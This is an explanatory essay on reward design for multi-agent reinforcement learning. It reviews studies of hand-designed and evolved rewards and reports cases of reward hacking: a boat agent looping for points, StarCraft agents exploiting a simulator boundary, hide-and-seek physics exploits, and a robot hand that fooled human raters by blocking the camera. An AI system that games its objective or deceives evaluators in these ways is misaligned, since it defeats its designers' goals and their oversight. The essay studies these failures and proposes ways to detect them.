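People usually design rewards by hand through trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reviewed published work on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. In all eight projects whose researchers explained their process, it reports, the researchers had written a weighted sum and then adjusted its weights or terms until the agent drove acceptably. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had used trial and error for their most recent reward.

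Booth and colleagues then studied the consequences in a version of Singh and colleagues' grid world, where an agent has to drink before it can eat. They trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 reward tables with a discount factor of 0.99 and ranked the tables by how many steps the agents spent without hunger during training. They then repeated this with a discount factor of 0.8. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1. Ignoring ties, two randomly chosen tables kept the same order about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With one table, agents spent more than seven times as many steps without hunger at 0.8 as at 0.99.

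Changing the learning rate disrupted the ranking almost as much. Booth and colleagues also compared four learning algorithms on 107 reward tables, most of them written by people. The highest correlation between any two algorithms was 0.25. They call this overfitting, because a reward can suit one algorithm so closely that it works badly with another.

This result supports evolving rewards during training. In Capture the Flag, PBT kept changing each agent's learning rate and other settings, so even a carefully tuned fixed reward table could have stopped suiting the agent. An evolved table can change along with those settings. For the same reason, Booth and colleagues suggest that methods that choose a reward first and then tune everything else may lose performance.

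An evolved reward table may also work only for the learner that produced it. Testing this would mean training other kinds of agent on the same table, which would be difficult with Capture the Flag because the preprint doesn't give the full evolved tables.

To see how people design rewards, Booth and colleagues gave 30 participants an hour to choose a reward table, an algorithm and its settings for the grid world. The participants tried an average of 4.1 different tables. Sixteen submitted a reward that failed to encode the task in at least some layouts, meaning that even a perfect learner would have done worse at staying fed than one given the plain measure of success.

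Many of these mistakes arose because participants ranked the four states from best to worst and gave each a number to match, without working out what an agent would do to maximise the total. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and 1 for being neither. An agent with this reward does best to stay at the water and drink for ever, collecting 0.3 on nearly every step, even though the ranking looks sensible. If the agent sets out for food nine steps away, the longest distance in the smaller grid, it has about a 61% chance of becoming thirsty on the way. If it does, it can't eat and loses 1 point on every step back to the water.

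Overfitting was common here too. Booth and colleagues tested every table the participants had tried on three standard algorithms. Of the 22 people who had tried several tables and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 had rejected a table that clearly beat their final choice on at least one algorithm. This is a loose definition of overfitting, because a reward could count as overfit while working well with the algorithm its designer had chosen. One participant replaced a table with another whose numbers were mostly 50 to 150 times larger, and with one of the standard algorithms, the total time without hunger fell from about 138,000 steps to about 1,000.

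Almost all participants (97%) added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the plain measure. The plain measure was the best of the 107 tables for two of the four algorithms, but a similarly simple reward had done very poorly in Singh and colleagues' original experiment.

Most of the participants were students, and an hour is far less than a research team would spend on a serious project. But the problem was also much easier, with four numbers to choose instead of 13 and agents that trained in minutes. The results suggest that an evolved reward could fairly easily beat what designers typically produce. Beating the best reward they could produce with enough time and compute would be harder, and Quake's points are a poor substitute for either the typical reward or the best one.

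### Games against people

People are useful opponents for judging the whole agent because none of the agents trained with them. Jaderberg and colleagues recruited 40 people with experience of first-person video games and split them into five tournaments of eight. Each person played two games against scripted bots and then seven in randomly mixed teams of people and agents. They couldn't talk to each other, and nobody told them which kind of agent they were playing with. In a separate test, two professional games testers played as a team against a fixed pair of agents and could talk as much as they liked.

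| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 40 players, new maps | Two humans captured 16 fewer flags per game than two full FTW agents |
| Two testers on one fixed, complex map | The testers won consistently after six hours of practice |
| The same testers with a new map for every game | The testers won 25% of games and drew 6.3% |
| Agents with a 267-millisecond delay | Strong players won 21% of games, intermediate players 12% and testers 30% |

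In the tournament, people beat a pair of full agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and even then only 5% of the time. In a survey, participants rated the agents as more collaborative than the human players.

Faster reactions and better aim explain part of the agents' advantage over people. The agents tried to tag a newly visible opponent after 258 milliseconds on average, compared with 559 for people, and hit with 80% of their attempts, compared with 48%. To measure the effect of aim, Jaderberg and colleagues randomly cancelled some of the agents' tags in games against scripted bots. When accuracy fell from 80% to 40%, the agents' chance of winning fell from 100% to 90%. At roughly human accuracy, the agents still won more often than people did against the same bots, but their average lead in flags was about the same as people's.

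Jaderberg and colleagues later tested the role of reaction time more directly by training new agents that saw everything 267 milliseconds late, or four frames at 15 frames a second. These agents tagged about as often as human players and still won most of their games against them, so speed can't fully explain the agents' advantage.

The testers' success on the fixed map showed that the agents did not adapt to their opponents' strategy, a weakness the tournament could not reveal. The testers played exploratory games to learn which routes the agents preferred, drew maps, and coordinated their captures to avoid those routes. This preparation no longer worked when the map changed every game.

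These results don't measure how much the evolved reward contributed. The tournament included the full agent and the version without the two-speed memory, both with evolved rewards, but no agent trained on Quake's points. Having people also play against the PBT agents trained on Quake's points, under the same conditions, would have been a good test of the reward. So would having the testers try to exploit those agents, which they might have found easier or harder.

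### Strong play with rewards from human games

AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, learned from match results and human play. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, first trained networks to imitate recorded human games and then used reinforcement learning to raise their win rate. The second stage penalized agents when their action probabilities moved away from those of the imitation network. Some agents also received a reward for following a strategy from a human game, such as the order in which a player put up buildings. The final agents ranked above 99.8% of rated human players.

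Vinyals and colleagues used a smaller version of the experiment, with one map and one of the game's three races, to test how much the human data mattered. They rated the results on an Elo scale where a bot that does nothing scores 0.

| Training | Elo |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for leaving human play | 1,400 |
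| The same, with human strategies to follow as well | 1,540 |

Reinforcement learning alone added only 84 points to imitation. The penalty added another 380, so a signal from human play made a large difference even after the agents had learned to imitate that play. Agents can evidently reach top-level play in games with thousands of actions without an evolved internal reward.

AlphaStar is not directly comparable to the Capture the Flag agents. Each side in its games had a single player, so it never had to divide credit among teammates. More importantly, it started from a policy trained by imitating human games, and Vinyals and colleagues found that imitation alone ranked it above 84% of rated players. An agent that good wins some games and loses others for understandable reasons, so match results gave it useful information from the start. The Capture the Flag agents began with random play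 and no human games to copy, which is when a dense reward matters most. Where plenty of human games exist, comparing evolved rewards with imitation would be at least as informative as comparing them with hand-picked points.

### What happens when budgets are equal

Recent work on rewards written by language models shows how much a common test can change the way methods compare. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) introduced BIRD, a benchmark that implements competing methods in one codebase. Its main comparison covered six published methods and two new ones on 21 simulated robot tasks. Every method used the same language model to write rewards and the same learning algorithm on each group of tasks. All but one trained 40 policies per search, and the researchers repeated each search five or ten times per task.

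Under these conditions, the published methods differed surprisingly little in performance. REvolve was the strongest on three of the four groups of tasks, and no other method was consistently ahead of the rest. One method, CARD, used about a tenth of the training and did worse, but by less than the difference in compute would suggest. The researchers also tested 30 individual design choices, some from these methods and some of their own. Only four clearly helped, though many had looked promising in the work that introduced them. The advantage that an evolved reward showed in one Capture the Flag experiment could also shrink when retested.

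BIRD deliberately used a fairly weak learning algorithm for some tasks, because a stronger one solved several of them with almost any reasonable reward. Similarly, in team games, if agents trained with either reward win nearly every match against scripted bots, those results can't show which reward is better.

The benchmark also measured how closely the generated rewards resembled the ones people had written for the same tasks. This resemblance had almost no correlation with how well the trained policies performed (−0.08 on one group of tasks and 0.08 on another). Researchers therefore can't judge an evolved reward by its resemblance to a sensible hand-written one, and have to train agents with both. BIRD's main comparison doesn't include hand-written rewards, because all eight of its methods search for rewards automatically. It also covers only robot control.

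### Separating the causes in a team game

A similar test in Capture the Flag could start from Quake's points and change one thing at a time. Every population would use the same network and PBT settings and face the same outside opponents.

| Reward | What an improvement on the previous row would show |
|---|---|
| Quake's points, with an overall multiplier that PBT can adjust | – |
| +1 or −1 for each of the 13 events, with the same kind of multiplier | The longer list of events and the penalties help |
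| The best of several tables tuned by hand | Careful choice of the weights helps |
| Varied starting tables that agents copy but never change | Selection among random tables beats the designer |
| Fully evolved tables | Changing the weights during training adds something more |

The fourth row is particularly useful because agents in Capture the Flag began with different reward tables, so copying alone could have spread a good one through the population. If performance were equal in the last two rows, the random 20% changes would have contributed little.

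Five runs per row would take 25 populations and about 84 million five-minute games, not counting the attempts needed to make the hand-tuned tables. Few groups have the computing power for that. Starting with simulated soccer would take less, as Samtani and colleagues' short training runs suggest. Liu and colleagues' reward for that game also had only four terms, so a designer could tune them properly, giving a stronger baseline for the evolved weights than Quake's points.

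## Checking for unintended behaviour

An agent can win matches in ways its designers would reject, for example by exploiting a bug in the simulator, and its rating won't show this. Another agent may lose because it pursues its internal reward at the expense of the match. Both faults are often called reward hacking, which means collecting a high reward in a way that defeats its purpose. With two learning loops it helps to separate them, because selecting agents by their wins tends to preserve the first fault and remove the second. A third fault appears only when conditions change.

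| Fault | Win rate during training | Effect of selecting on wins |
|---|---|---|
| An agent farms its internal reward | Stalls or falls | Tends to remove the fault |
| Agents exploit a flaw in the outer objective or the simulator | Rises | Spreads the fault |
| A habit from training persists when conditions change | Looks normal | None, because the harm comes later |

### Forty tags or five captures

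Suppose an agent's reward table gives 1 point for tagging an opponent and 7 for capturing the flag, and a match leaves time for either 40 tags or 5 captures. If we ignore discounting and all other events, tagging earns 40 points and capturing earns 35, so the agent learns to tag and its team loses.

After a single 20% cut to the reward for tagging, 40 tags earn 32 points, less than the 35 points from 5 captures. A 20% rise in the reward for capturing would also work, because 5 captures would then earn 42 points, more than the 40 points from 40 tags.

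Selection can favour a change in rewards only if at least one agent in the population has it. In Capture the Flag, each reward weight had a 5% chance of changing at an explore step. If increases and decreases are equally likely, one step has about a 4.8% chance of making the reward for a capture larger than the reward for a tag. If ten agents start with the same weights and each explores once, the chance that this happens in at least one of them is 39%. With fifty agents, it is 92%.

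The new table then has to change how the agent plays. An agent that has spent thousands of games tagging may almost never capture a flag, so reinforcement learning has few captures to learn from. Until the agent learns to score, it wins no more often than before, and a copy of another agent may replace it.

A rise in an agent's win rate is evidence of improvement only if it exceeds the noise in the measurement. After 1,000 games, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is 1.6 percentage points, so a rise from 50% to 60% would stand out, but a rise to 51% could be noise.

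Selection has much more difficulty finding a good reward table if the starting table is further from one. If a tag is worth 10 points, 40 tags earn 400, and the value of a tag must be cut by 20% 11 times to bring that total below 35. The agent keeps tagging after each of the first ten cuts, so those cuts don't help it win and selection doesn't favour them.

Selection can also fail to remove farming when it doesn't lower the win rate. An agent that tags opponents forty times may keep them so busy that its partner captures one flag and the team wins 1–0. The agent then has high fitness even though it ignores the flag.

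### Which rewards are safe to optimise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when training on a substitute reward can never make an agent worse at the real task. They call two rewards hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. Switching from π to π′ then looks like an improvement under one reward and a loss under the other. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable.

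In one example, a robot chooses which of three rooms to clean, and its owner values each clean room at 1. A reward of 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable, because switching from one choice of rooms to another never increases the reward while making the owner worse off. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because the robot earns more by cleaning only the attic than by cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer.

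The robot has only eight policies. Skalse and colleagues proved that hacking is much harder to rule out when policies can choose their actions at random, with any probabilities. Two rewards are then unhackable only if they rank all policies identically, or if one of them gives every policy the same return, in which case an agent can't learn anything from it.

An expected return is the sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there, with later occasions counting for less. We can picture a policy as a point whose coordinates are these frequencies, and a reward as the direction in which the return rises fastest. If two rewards point in even slightly different directions, some small change to the policy raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. Random policies allow such changes, even if we consider only policies that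 are close to the best or nearly deterministic.

In the tagging example, the 20% cut gets the agent to capture flags, but only at a certain level of skill. If the agent later learns to make 44 tags in a match, those tags will earn 35.2 points, and tagging will again be worth more than capturing flags.

Skalse and colleagues proved that an informative, unhackable substitute reward always exists for any finite list of policies that differ in how they act. PBT compares such a list, made up of its current agents. But reinforcement learning keeps producing policies that were not on the list, so an internal reward could rank all 30 agents in the same order as their win rates and still mislead their training later.

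The proofs cover one agent in a finite environment, with the same discount factor for both rewards, so they are only a rough guide to a team game. A hackable reward also doesn't necessarily lead an agent to a harmful policy. Skalse and colleagues say their definition may be too strict, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also calls it particularly strict. Skalse and colleagues recommend training a policy on a learned reward in a controlled setting, then validating that policy before deploying it.

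### Farming the internal reward

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) warned that a measure can appear to track a task closely until an agent optimises it strongly. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this with nine deliberately flawed rewards in four simulations: road traffic, an epidemic, blood sugar control and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each flawed reward, mostly varying the size of the agents' neural networks, and measured how well the agents did on the true reward.

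In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of those five, behaviour changed abruptly at a certain size. One traffic simulation, for example, rewarded a high average speed when the real aim was short journeys. Small networks learned to merge a car onto a highway, while larger ones stopped it on the ramp, which kept highway traffic moving but left the car's passengers stuck.

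Grouping the nine cases by the kind of flaw shows which ones an outer loop could correct.

| Flaw in the reward | Cases | Cases in which the true reward fell | Could new weights fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right terms, wrong weights | 4 | 1 | Yes |
| Wrong or missing terms | 4 | 3 | Only if the reward also has better terms |
| A term that covers only part of the system | 1 | 1 | Only if other terms cover the rest |

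Pan and colleagues created these flaws themselves, and nine cases are too few to estimate failure rates reliably. Still, four of the five failures involved the reward terms rather than their weights, and PBT could adjust only the weights in Capture the Flag.

Even a flaw in the reward weights can become harmful as training continues. In a Riverraid experiment, Pan and colleagues set the penalty for jerky movement too low. The true reward at first rose with the flawed one, then fell. An evolving reward has an advantage here because selection can respond when old weights stop leading to wins.

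*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems behaving in unexpected ways, many of them directly from the researchers involved. One concerns the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in which a separate agent controls each soldier. Its designers rewarded a team for damaging enemy health or shields. Some enemies' shields regenerate, and the agents learned to let them recover so that they could damage them again. Selection on wins would probably work against this, because waiting gives the enemy time to fight back. But if a team could do this for most of a battle and still win, selection would not remove the habit.

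Two of the other accounts involve scores built into a game, like Quake's points. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent circled a lagoon and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It scored 20% more on average than human players without finishing the race. In a 2021 competition based on the dungeon game NetHack, many high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels to kill monsters instead of pursuing the game's final goal.

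An outer loop could favour agents that reached the real goal, but only if some of them did. Success in NetHack is so rare that there would usually be no successful agents to select. Selection is easier in Capture the Flag, since one side usually wins once agents can score.

Opposing teams could also cooperate to exploit a reward. Under Quake's points, all four players score well if both teams leave their flags unguarded and take turns capturing them. Jaderberg and colleagues do not report this behaviour. In a population selected for winning, a team that also defended its flag would have an advantage over teams that only traded captures.

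### Exploits that win matches

Removing the dense reward prevents agents from farming it but doesn't prevent other exploits. In early experiments on the same StarCraft battles, researchers trained agents without reward shaping. As rewards rose, the researchers thought the agents were learning to fight. When they looked at the behaviour, they found the agents had learned to run out of the area where they controlled their soldiers, after which StarCraft's built-in program took over and fought the battle quite competently.

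An outer loop that selected for wins would have spread this policy through the population. The reward table would have seemed fine, because the agents were achieving the stated objective. The researchers had to change how the simulator handled its boundary.

A game with a simple objective can contain many exploits of this kind. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained agents to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. After a preparation phase, the hiders earned 1 point on each step if they were all out of sight and lost 1 otherwise. The seekers received the opposite reward. The only other reward term was a penalty for going too far outside the play area. The study used neither PBT nor evolved rewards.

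In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, the hiders learned to build shelters, and the seekers learned to climb in with ramps. The hiders then locked the ramps at the edge of the play area. After about 380 million games, the seekers began to climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter. This worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along without touching the ground. Hiders also learned to force a ramp through the wall by pushing it into a corner at a certain angle.

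The hiders eventually responded to the seekers' riding on boxes by locking the boxes too. Competition can therefore limit an exploit if the other side can counter it. In an early version with an endless floor, the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it. The seekers could not counter this, so the designers had to enclose the play area.

Evolution can also exploit a badly chosen fitness measure. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) gathered cases in which artificial evolution subverted researchers' intentions or exposed bugs in their code. Dharna and colleagues retell a case in which researchers tried to evolve a circuit that produced a steady 25 kHz signal. Evolution instead produced a radio receiver that amplified signals from nearby computers. These signals were stable enough over the 2-millisecond test to earn an almost perfect score.

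A match result is harder to fake than a 2-millisecond signal, but it depends on the other players as well as the simulator. Dharna and colleagues describe a problem with this kind of score in PAIRED, a method in which one program sets challenges for two agents and is scored on the gap between their results. The score is meant to favour challenges that the weaker agent could still learn to meet. In a robot-control task, however, the program appeared to distinguish between the agents and make the task harder for the weaker one, which widened the gap without providing useful practice.

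Elo ratings also come from comparisons between agents. In principle, an agent that recognised particular partners or opponents could distort the ratings by playing differently with each one. The random teams in Capture the Flag make this harder but don't rule it out.

### Habits that outlast their reward

Suppose a large reward for picking up the flag teaches an agent to wait in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear. If a new version of the game puts the flag somewhere else, the agent may still wait there, even though it can run, aim and carry a flag as well as before. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent keeps its skills but uses them for something that no longer serves the goal. Selection during training cannot detect this problem, because waiting in the base helped the agent win the training games.

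Jaderberg and colleagues reduced this risk by varying the maps and partners during training. They then tested the agents on unseen maps, some larger than those used in training, and in teams of one to four players instead of two. The agents continued to play well, including with partners they had never played with before. This suggests that they had not just learned habits for particular maps or teammates.

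But the maps came from the same generator and the basic rules stayed the same. The agents also could not change some of their habits when they lost, such as the preferred routes that the two professional testers exploited on a fixed map.

The fetch test, which removes the opponents, gives a more ambiguous result. Full agents that had trained on Capture the Flag scored fewer flags than those that had trained on fetch. Some of the gap could come from habits learned in Capture the Flag, such as guarding a flag that nobody will take, but the agents may also have lacked practice at fetch. Measuring how long each kind of agent stayed near its own flag would help separate the two explanations.

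Baker and colleagues tested whether skills from hide-and-seek carried over to five new tasks. The agents kept most of their networks and trained further on each task. They did slightly better than agents without earlier training on three of the tasks. But they learned to build a shelter around a cylinder slightly more slowly than agents that started from scratch, even though the hiders had built shelters throughout their earlier training. This result concerns skills more than goals, but it shows that a familiar-looking behaviour can depend heavily on the conditions in which it developed.

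An agent can also fail in this way by exploiting errors in its simulator. In another case from Dharna and colleagues, an agent trained entirely inside a neural network that imitated the shooter Doom, and it learned to move in ways that stopped the monsters from firing or made their fireballs disappear. These movements relied on errors in the imitation, so the policy would fail in the real game.

### Comparing kinds of reward

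Win rates cannot show whether evolved rewards lead to fewer exploits than rewards written by people or language models. One population may beat another because its agents are less prone to collecting internal reward at the expense of winning, or because they are better at exploiting the simulator.

Collections of anecdotes can't settle the question either. People wrote several of the hacked rewards in the cases above, but they have also written most of the rewards in use. Dharna and colleagues chose their examples because they were surprising, so the examples don't show how often agents hack any kind of reward.

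Zhao and colleagues' navigation study comes closer to checking for unintended behaviour, because it measured a side effect as well as success. Their evolved reward led to fewer collisions than the human-written one, but the robot spent nearly twice as much time in people's predicted paths. A comparison based only on success and collisions would not have shown this. However, it is only one side effect in one simulator, and it need not involve reward hacking.

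A more direct test would be to plant known exploits in a game. One could let agents collect reward repeatedly without helping their team, and another could let them win through a bug. Researchers would then train several populations with each kind of reward, using the same networks and amount of training, and count how many found each exploit. Selection on wins should help against the first exploit but not the second, and it might make the second spread faster.

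### A checking procedure

The first check is to plot each reward term's contribution (its weight times how often the event happens in a match) over training, alongside the win rate against fixed opponents. In the tagging example, the contribution from tags would rise while the win rate stayed flat or fell.

This plot will miss any exploit that helps the agent win, because the reward and the win rate rise together. A positive correlation also isn't strong evidence of safety. Pan and colleagues compared the flawed and true rewards over 30 runs of the same agent and found reward hacking even where the two were strongly correlated.

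Researchers can find out what a reward term does by copying a saved population, setting that term's weight to zero in every agent, and comparing it with an unchanged copy after further training. The weight will stay at zero because PBT only multiplies it. For Capture the Flag, the test needs 13 altered populations and one unchanged one. If each agent plays another 10,000 games, the test takes about 1.05 million games, less than a third of the original run.

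Removing reward terms one at a time misses overlaps between them. If rewards for picking up and capturing the flag both encourage attack, removing either one may change the agent's behaviour little. The agent may also keep an old habit for thousands of games after the reward for it is removed, so its behaviour should be measured only after it has had time to adjust.

Tests with unseen partners and maps can reveal habits that depend on familiar conditions. They should include changes that separate the reward from the goal, such as moving the place where a flag reappears. Skilled players should also have time to look for weaknesses on a single map, as the testers did. These tests will miss a bug that exists on every map, and problems that appear only under changes nobody thought to try.

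Someone also has to watch the agents play, as the StarCraft researchers' experience shows. The sample should include both random matches and unusual ones, such as those in which an agent earned a high internal reward but lost. If an exploit appears in 1% of matches, watching 100 random matches gives a 63% chance of seeing it at least once, and watching 300 gives a 95% chance. At five minutes each, 300 matches take 25 hours to watch.

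Watching agents play can miss exploits that are rare or develop later. In hide-and-seek, the defence against ramps appeared after about 110 million games, and Baker and colleagues expected no new strategies after it. The seekers began riding boxes about 270 million games later. Researchers therefore have to keep watching for as long as the agents train.

Software can help choose which matches to watch, but it isn't reliable enough to replace people. Pan and colleagues tested detectors that compared an agent's choices with those of a trusted agent. Each of the three detectors they tabulated ranked a problematic agent above an acceptable one less than 60% of the time on at least one of five tasks, compared with 50% for guessing.

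The last check is to track outcomes that fitness leaves out. For Capture the Flag, these could include how long an agent stands idle, how often it abandons a teammate and how much time it spends outside the normal play area. Such measures catch only problems that someone has anticipated, and a single number can be hard to interpret. For example, Baker and colleagues tracked the furthest that any box moved, and this distance rose only slightly when the seekers learned to ride boxes.

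The Capture the Flag study's only measure of how people experienced the agents as partners was the survey in which participants rated them more collaborative than the human players. Jaderberg and colleagues report this result in one sentence of their post, without the question's wording, the scale or the scores. Participants may have preferred the agents partly because they won more often. All the agents in the tournament had evolved rewards, so we can't tell from the survey whether those rewards made them better partners than Quake's points would have. A collaboration rating is also weak evidence of how the agents treated their opponents or whether they exploited the simulator.

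Adding such ratings to fitness would favour agents that look collaborative, whether or not they are. In another of Dharna and colleagues' cases, people judged video clips of a robot hand learning to grasp objects. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding the object. At least some of the measures used to check an agent should therefore stay out of both its reward and its fitness.
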